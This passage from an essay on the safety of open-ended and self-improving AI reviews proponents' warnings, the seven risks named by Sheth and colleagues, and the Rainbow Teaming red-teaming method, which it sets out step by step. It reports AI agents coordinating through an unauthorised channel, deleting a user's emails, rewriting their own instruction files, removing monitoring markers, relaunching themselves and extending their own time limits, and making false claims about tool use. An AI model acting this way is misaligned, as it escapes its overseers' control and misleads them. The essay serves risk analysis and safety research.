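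Other studies found that AI could add variety. In one by Ashkinaze and colleagues, people who saw AI-generated ideas produced a more diverse set of ideas collectively, but their individual ideas were no better. Shiiku and colleagues compared networks of AI systems, of people, and of both, with 879 human participants. The AI-only networks started out creative but lost diversity with each round, and the mixed networks ended up the most diverse. The effect seems to depend on how people use AI. Those who explore widely and reject many of its suggestions add something of their own, while those who accept the first answer mostly don't. Many of these experiments lasted only one session, which is too short to show the effects of years of use.

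### Whether bounded members make a bounded whole

A collective whose members all have limited tasks still needs a source of new tasks. In an autocurriculum, members unintentionally create new tasks for one another, while in a company, managers supply them. If an AI coordinator assigns the work, it is choosing goals, so dividing the labour has only moved that choice to another part of the system.

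A deeper problem with the argument for safety is its premise that the group produces things no member aims at or could produce alone. If that is true, inspecting each member separately cannot reveal everything the group will do. Anyone who relies on this property for invention also has to expect it to cause harm that nobody intended.

Harm can result when many individually permitted actions add up. If 1,000 agents may each send a website ten requests a minute, all of them can obey the rule while the site receives 10,000 requests a minute and goes down. The ruined pasture is the same kind of case. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*, argue more generally that components which are each aligned with human values can interact in ways that are not aligned. They report no experiment on this, but the point needs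 little support because economists and ecologists have described many such cases.

Members of a group may also stop respecting their limits. Leibo and colleagues compare a group to a body, whose cells normally suppress their own competition. In cancer this control breaks down, and cells multiply at the body's expense. Limits on AI agents likewise depend on enforcement. In August 2026 METR reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had coordinated through an unauthorised channel.

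Limits on individual agents are still useful. An agent without access to a laboratory cannot run a dangerous experiment itself, whatever other agents suggest. But somebody also has to limit the population as a whole, for example by capping the resources the agents use together and controlling the channels and shared records through which they influence each other. If other agents do the monitoring, they are part of the population too, and somebody has to monitor them. Central monitoring of messages would at least fit well with the evolved sharing programs, which already need access to everything.

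A group of agents can be tested as a whole before release, but a small trial may mislead. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) warns that simulations of language-model groups can be sensitive to seemingly minor design choices, and that each large run is expensive. Earlier work found that gossip could sustain cooperation among five or nine agents, but in a large population the same two agents may never meet again.

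## What proponents have said about safety

Several researchers who promote open-ended AI have also published warnings about it. They value these systems for their ability to surprise, but worry that this makes it harder for designers to predict whether what the systems produce will be harmless.

### A process that might run away

Clune wrote in 2019 that the largest danger of his own proposal was that an AI-generating algorithm is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in intelligence greater than our own. He thought this approach could be an exception to the slow, predictable progress many AI researchers expect, because an algorithm might do little of interest until somebody added a missing ingredient, then improve rapidly on the same amount of computing power. A scientist could start an experiment, go to sleep and wake up to find that it had worked. He considered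 this unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress first.

He also thought that the resulting AI would be less likely to share human values than one that people had assembled piece by piece. The conditions that produce intelligence fastest might also produce bad values. A researcher who copied the violent competition of nature might, without intending to, produce deceptive and cruel winners, because those traits help in that simulated world. If people believed, even wrongly, that such competition was the fastest route, some organisation would have a reason to take it.

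Clune expected the resulting AI to be a black box, but he was unsure how much this mattered, since nobody understands the inner workings of ordinary neural networks very well either. Years of later study might explain how such an AI works, but he wrote that, for safety, people need that understanding around the time the AI becomes powerful.

Clune was also concerned that an algorithm that imitates evolution might cause suffering. Animals suffered on an enormous scale during the evolution that led to human intelligence, and this might happen again if simulated creatures can feel. He asked whether society should ban such algorithms even if the suffering helped them to work, and left the question open. He expected many readers to dismiss the concern as science fiction and thought that raising it was a risk to his career.

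He published the proposal anyway, arguing that technology has done more good than harm on balance, though he allowed that this one might be an exception. He also argued that society can prepare better if it knows about the path and its risks. Finally, he found it hard to imagine that nobody would take the path if it really is the fastest. This last argument is weaker than the others. It is a good reason to prepare for the technology but not much of a reason to help build it, because every developer can use the same argument, and each one who acts on it makes the outcome more likely.

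### Three levels of incentives

A year later, Ecoffet and colleagues, including Clune, distinguished three levels to show where an open-ended search can depart from what its designers want. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, which normally includes that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are the pressure the algorithm applies to its candidates. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents themselves pursue, if they can learn. Their case study treats biological evolution as if somebody had started it to obtain beneficial general intelligence.

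| Level | A program that labels photographs | Biological evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | Correct labels | Beneficial general intelligence |
| Explicit incentives | A higher share of correct labels | Survival and reproduction |
| Agent incentives | None, since the program does not act | Hunger, sexual desire and other drives |

The photograph program is explicitly rewarded for what its designer wants, whereas evolution rewards survival and reproduction, which don't specify intelligence, let alone beneficial intelligence. An experimenter who imitates evolution is guessing that this pressure will produce the desired by-product, so Ecoffet and colleagues suspect that open-ended search is harder to control than ordinary training.

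Agents can also depart from their explicit incentives. Hunger kept human ancestors alive when food was scarce, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does. An AI agent could likewise keep following a drive that was useful only in its training environment.

Most AI safety research tries to prevent such a gap. The standard example is an imaginary superintelligence that takes over the planet because it wants only to make paperclips, although it could understand how trivial that goal is. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that people have done better. People question their inborn desires, use birth control, and care about justice, art and love, which a society devoted to maximum reproduction would drop as inefficient. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth exists because humans departed from the incentives that produced them, and it might be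 desirable for AI agents to do the same.

But this judges evolution from the point of view of the humans it produced. In an AI project, people would be in evolution's position and the AI in ours. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet we use birth control. An AI that outgrew its incentives might come to value justice, or something that people would hate. Ecoffet and colleagues recognise the problem. They write that safety may depend on whether the agents respect people's moral worth, and that this is more likely if there are objective moral truths that any rational agent can discover. Philosophers have long disputed whether such truths exist, so they are a weak basis for a safety plan.

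Attempts to steer living things have had mixed results. People bred wolves into dogs, and a breeding experiment produced tame foxes within about 30 generations. But cane toads brought to Australia to control a pest damaged the wildlife and failed to control the pest, and an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". The breeders of dogs and foxes selected directly for the trait they wanted and kept control of the animals, while the toads and bees spread through environments that nobody controlled. Four cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that containment matters at least as much as the choice of incentives.

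Ecoffet and colleagues said they had few confident recommendations and proposed experiments instead. One is to run an open-ended search for a while, copy it into several runs that differ only in their random numbers, and measure how far the copies drift apart. If they end up with similar products, designers have some hope of predicting what kind of thing the search will find. Another would forbid some cells of a MAP-Elites grid and require the program to find excellent solutions for the permitted cells without ever finding a good one for a forbidden cell. In the simplest version, a robot would have to discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever hitting a wall. Ordinary novelty search cannot do this, because it learns what a candidate does by running it.

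### Guidance, society and unplanned failures

Hughes and colleagues also devote a section of their 2024 paper to safety. They write that solutions to the problems it lists should be a minimum specification, and that nobody should strive to build a powerful open-ended system without them. One requirement is that people can still understand what the system produces. If they could not, the system would also stop being open-ended for them.

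Even an open-ended system that only produces knowledge can produce something dangerous, such as a chemical method with both medical and military uses. The danger grows if the system has agency and acts on its ideas immediately. In 2024, open-ended systems acted only in narrow simulations. Hughes and colleagues regard open-ended search as a very aggressive form of exploration. They hope that safety methods from reinforcement learning will carry over, such as those that keep a learning agent away from dangerous situations or penalise its side effects.

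Guiding an open-ended system is harder than guiding an ordinary agent, because there is often no well-defined objective to adjust. In a field as broad as mathematics, it could also end up pursuing obscure theorems. Hughes and colleagues infer that the mechanisms that make a system safe will also make it useful. This is only partly true, because a user who can steer a system away from useless proteins can also steer it towards toxic ones, which may be very interesting.

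Some proponents also ask how institutions can prepare for inventions that nobody can list in advance. They want decision-makers to be ready to change rules quickly after an invention appears, and to weigh the need for information against the risk that a harmful product becomes entrenched while they wait. They cite flash crashes, in which financial market prices collapse within minutes, as an example of the feedback loops to avoid.

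Finally, proponents warn that parts that are safe separately may fail together. For example, two open-ended systems might interfere with each other until neither produced anything new, leaving society unable to respond to new problems.

Since nobody can predict all such failures, Hughes and colleagues want the combination of people and AI to be "anti-fragile", Nassim Taleb's word for things that get stronger under stress. Each failure would lead to better monitoring and a faster response to the next one. Aviation improved somewhat like this, as investigators learned from each crash, but a crash does limited damage and investigators survive to study it. The approach suits frequent, limited harms but offers little protection against a first failure that is irreversible.

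Kenneth Stanley has since presented open-endedness as a source of safety. In 2025 he, Joel Lehman and others published *Evolution and the Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, whose title refers to the economist Frank Knight's idea of uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to. The paper argues that machine learning neglects robustness to a future that differs in kind from the past, whereas evolution achieves it by maintaining many different ways of life, some of which survive whatever happens. This is a fair point about life as a whole but less comforting for any particular species, since most species that have ever lived are extinct.

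### From papers to a company

Clune later co-founded Recursive with Tim Rocktäschel, who co-wrote the 2024 paper. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune writes that he has thought about the question for more than a decade and lost sleep over it. He calls the risks tremendous and mentions that he co-wrote a paper in *Science* urging humanity to make AI safety a priority. So he does not seem to have changed his mind about the danger since 2019, when he recommended the path to others.

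Recursive's website repeats the claim that open-ended self-improvement is the fastest path to superintelligence, and adds, "Throughout, we will prioritize safety." GV, its investor, says the system will experiment to improve itself safely, but names no safeguard. Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, wants the whole cycle of improvement to run without people. That is hard to reconcile with the informed human oversight that Rocktäschel and his co-authors asked for in 2024, unless people check something else, such as which projects may run and what may leave the laboratory. Socher does seem to leave people one large decision. According to NDTV, he expects the great question to become how to allocate computing power, for instance which disease to cure first. Making that decision sets the system's goals but does not check its methods.

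Some people outside the field object to the whole project. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He argues that the process accelerates as AI takes over more of it, because AI works much faster than people. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, is calmer and notes that developers have for years used each generation of models to help write the code for the next. The two are partly talking about different things, since companies apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to anything from AI feedback on a model to full autonomy.

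Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that there are not even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. He also uses game theory to analyse whether to start recursive self-improvement when a rival faces the same choice. Clune feared similar competition in 2019, writing that some organisations might accept a dangerous method because it was faster.

### Seven risks

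The most detailed criticism comes from Sheth and colleagues, who share much of the proponents' outlook. They use the 2024 definition of open-endedness, expect benefits from such systems and thank Lehman for discussing their paper with them. In the paper, first published in 2025 and revised for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they want researchers to address seven risks before large-scale deployment.

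| Risk | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Artifacts become harder to predict, so people cannot foresee the harmful ones |
| Creativity at the expense of control | There is no fixed objective to correct, and earlier guidance goes out of date |
| Misalignment | Values come from the whole process and can drift after a test |
| Poor traceability | Small early differences grow, so nobody can rerun the process to find a cause |
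| Wasted resources | Useful results may come late or never |
| Harm to society | New artifacts arrive faster than institutions can absorb them, and it is unclear who is responsible |
| Trade-offs | Speed, novelty and safety compete |

As an example of wasted resources, they cite FunSearch, which needed about a million iterations to find a useful rule for packing items into bins. Several other examples involve OpenClaw, an AI agent that people let act on their own accounts and computers. One user had told it to ask for confirmation before acting on a real email inbox. When its working memory filled up, the software compressed the conversation and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. In another report, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and its owner noticed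 only two weeks later.

The email case involved a long-running agent with a faulty memory and had nothing to do with novelty. The other case is closer to the proponents' concern, because the agent changed the text meant to guide it. A test on the first day would not have covered what the agent had become by the fourteenth.

### Whether novelty makes harm unpredictable

Sheth and colleagues base the risk of unpredictability on the definition of open-endedness. If a system meets the novelty condition, an observer whose knowledge stops at some moment will always find later artifacts that are even harder to predict. They conclude that people have a limited ability to anticipate harmful outcomes.

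The conclusion does not follow, as a simple example not taken from their paper shows. A point starts at zero and moves up or down by 2 at each step, with equal probability. Like the random walk with normally distributed steps, this walk is both novel and learnable. The most likely position has a probability of 50 percent two steps ahead, about 25 percent ten steps ahead, and only 8 percent 100 steps ahead. Yet the point always lands on an even number. If only odd numbers are harmful, an observer who knows the rule can conclude that the walk will always be safe without being able to predict its position.

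This is consistent with the paper's definition of risk as the expected harm of a future artifact, given what the observer knows. In this example, that expected harm is zero at every step. The paper also concedes that a loss of alignment cannot be derived from novelty and learnability alone.

Now suppose the harmful positions are those more than 100 away from zero. The point cannot reach them in its first 50 steps. The chance of finding it there is less than one in a million at step 100 but about 61 percent at step 10,000, and given unlimited time the point is certain to reach a harmful position. In this case Sheth and colleagues are right that a certificate issued early is worthless later, no matter how long the point has stayed safe.

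People can rule out a harm if they can state it precisely, no permitted step can produce it, and the system cannot change which steps are permitted. For example, a program on a computer with no network connection cannot email anybody as long as the isolation holds, and people can know this without predicting what code it will write.

Many of the harms people worry about cannot be identified by a simple rule. Chemists have no simple way to tell from a formula whether a substance is poisonous, and whether an essay misleads people depends on its readers. Somebody has to test or predict such effects, and predictions tend to be least reliable for whatever is most unlike earlier cases, so novelty makes these harms harder to foresee.

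The guarantee also fails if the process can change its own rule. If a random change let the point move by 3, it would reach odd numbers. Systems that edit their own code run this risk, as when the Darwin Gödel Machine agent removed its monitoring markers. Checking each new version in advance has a limit too. Henry Rice proved in the 1950s that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given behaviour. A designer can still reject every program that a checker fails to prove safe, but will then also reject some harmless ones, possibly including some of the most original.

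Sheth and colleagues propose keeping exploration within a set distance of behaviour known to be safe. This works only if similar behaviours carry similar risks, and two molecules that differ by a single atom can have very different effects. They also propose limiting how much more complex or novel each artifact may be than the last. This gives people time to check but does not limit where the system ends up, just as the walk never moves more than 2 at a time and still passes 100. Their third proposal is a set of rules that the system must never violate, with language models to interpret them. A precise rule can hold at every step, as the walk always stays on even numbers, but a language model applying an instruction to avoid harm still has to predict what will be harmful.

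### Speed, novelty and safety

The seventh risk is a triangle of trade-offs. Sheth and colleagues maintain that no open-ended system can maximise speed, novelty and safety together, and that improving any two "necessarily degrades the third". They call this structural but do not prove it. They describe the three quantities in words, without measures that would allow a proof.

The claim is not universally true, at least if safety means never producing a specified harm. Steps of 4 instead of 2 make the walk harder to predict, and a faster computer makes it run faster, but neither change ever produces an odd number.

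The triangle is plausible as a rule of thumb, since checking takes time and unfamiliar things take longer to check. Its proponents again cite OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch. Its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that growth can happen faster than security work, as it has with much ordinary software. It does not separate the effect of novelty from that of speed, and it cannot show that a better-funded security team would have failed.

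Sheth and colleagues recommend choosing the balance by application, allowing freer exploration in art and games than in robotics or drug discovery. This advice is sensible even if the triangle does not hold.

Some suggest that groups of agents may learn to regulate themselves. Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination in a controlled setting is not evidence of long-term safety in an open one. This is right, and coordinated agents can do more damage than uncoordinated ones. Others hold that constraints on open-ended systems will either fail or destroy what makes the systems useful. Sheth and colleagues respond that they want early analysis of the risks, not broad restrictions on development, and that this analysis may also prevent hasty overregulation later. This reply is more moderate than their opening statement, where they ask for the risks to be addressed "before further development".

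The remaining view is that open-ended methods make AI safer because they find weaknesses that people would miss. Sheth and colleagues agree that this is an important advantage, but argue that the same mechanisms can also produce failures that are harder to predict. Their main example of such a method is Rainbow Teaming.

### Rainbow Teaming

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. For a language model, this usually means writing prompts that get it to give a harmful answer. People are slow at this, and automated methods tend to repeat whichever attack works. In 2024, Samvelyan, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced Rainbow Teaming to produce attacks that are both effective and varied. It is a version of MAP-Elites in which the candidates are prompts.

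1. Set up a grid with ten kinds of harm, such as fraud or violence, along one side and ten styles of attack, such as role play or an appeal to emotion, along the other. Each of the 100 cells can hold one prompt.
2. Pick a prompt from the grid, and pick a cell for its offspring, with a preference for cells whose current prompt works badly.
3. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell's kind of harm, and then its style of attack. Discard the result if it is too similar to the original.
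4. Send the new prompt and the one already in the cell to the target model, the model under test.
5. Have another language model judge which of the two answers is more harmful. Ask it several times and take the majority verdict.
6. If the new prompt wins, put it in the cell. Go back to step 2.

The preference in step 2 matters because a prompt about fraud may turn into an effective prompt about violence, another example of the stepping-stone idea. Samvelyan and colleagues reported that more than 90 percent of the resulting prompts succeeded against every model they tested, including several versions of Meta's Llama 2.

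They then retrained the smallest Llama 2 chat model on prompts the method had produced, paired with safe answers. On similar prompts held out of the training, the success rate of attacks fell from 92 percent to 0.3 percent. But when they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, roughly 40 percent of the new attacks worked. This result supports repeating the process, and it also shows why a good score on known attacks is weak evidence of safety.

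Rainbow Teaming uses a language model to judge the answers, so its search can be only as good as that model's judgement. People choose the kinds of harm and styles of attack that make up its grid of 100 cells, so the grid has no place for a danger they left out. Rainbow Teaming is not open-ended by the standard of endless novelty, because it optimises one fixed objective within those predefined cells. It is still useful, and it is easier to trust because people decided what it should look for.

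Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models lists a technique inspired by Rainbow Teaming as one source of adversarial prompts for safety training. In 2026 GV named Rainbow Teaming among the achievements of Recursive's founders. NDTV describes it as two AI systems that evolve together, with a rigour no human team could match. But in the original method only the attacks evolve, and the target stays the same until researchers retrain it. The published results also don't establish that human teams couldn't match its rigour.

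Sheth and colleagues would like such methods to attack an entire open-ended process, including its environment and memory. That would be much harder because an open-ended system may change before the tester has learned how to attack it, whereas Rainbow Teaming can send thousands of prompts to an unchanging model.

### Recommendations and practice

The people who warn about the risks of open-ended AI often build it too. Clune, for example, co-authored both the Darwin Gödel Machine and the first version of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's automated researcher. Proponents and critics agree on several precautions, which can be compared with what the two projects did.

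| Precaution | The AI Scientist (2024) | Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the system | Little isolation at first | Each agent ran in a sandbox with a time limit |
| Keep people in oversight | People reviewed the results afterwards | People could trace every change afterwards, but the cycle ran without their approval |
| Limit self-modification | The system was not meant to modify its own limits, but nothing reliably stopped it | Agents could edit their own code but not the language model or the benchmark |

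The AI Scientist's developers reported several problems when they ran the system without proper isolation. In one run, it changed its code so that it kept relaunching itself, and someone had to intervene. In another, it filled nearly a terabyte of storage with saved copies of its work. When experiments exceeded their time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. The developers recommended running the system in a container, with restricted internet access and a cap on storage.

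Zhang and colleagues took more care with the Darwin Gödel Machine a year later, and they also ran an experiment on a safety problem, the agents' false claims about tools they had not used. This is close to the continuous safety evaluation that Sheth and colleagues ask for, although it was separate from the main run. Earlier systems such as POET needed fewer precautions because their walkers existed only in a physics simulator.

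Isolation has therefore become more common, and it is the precaution that hinders researchers least. Limits on self-modification are less likely to last, since Zhang and colleagues suggest dropping some of them in future versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine, and Hyperagents has already relaxed one. These limits kept the Darwin Gödel Machine checkable, but they also made it less open-ended.

No one outside the projects required these precautions. Clune asked each scientist to take care, and Hughes and colleagues asked researchers to pursue safety and open-endedness together. Sheth and colleagues go further. They want policymakers to mandate audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems, though they do not say what would count as sufficiently capable, with companies, governments and outside researchers evaluating catastrophic risks jointly.
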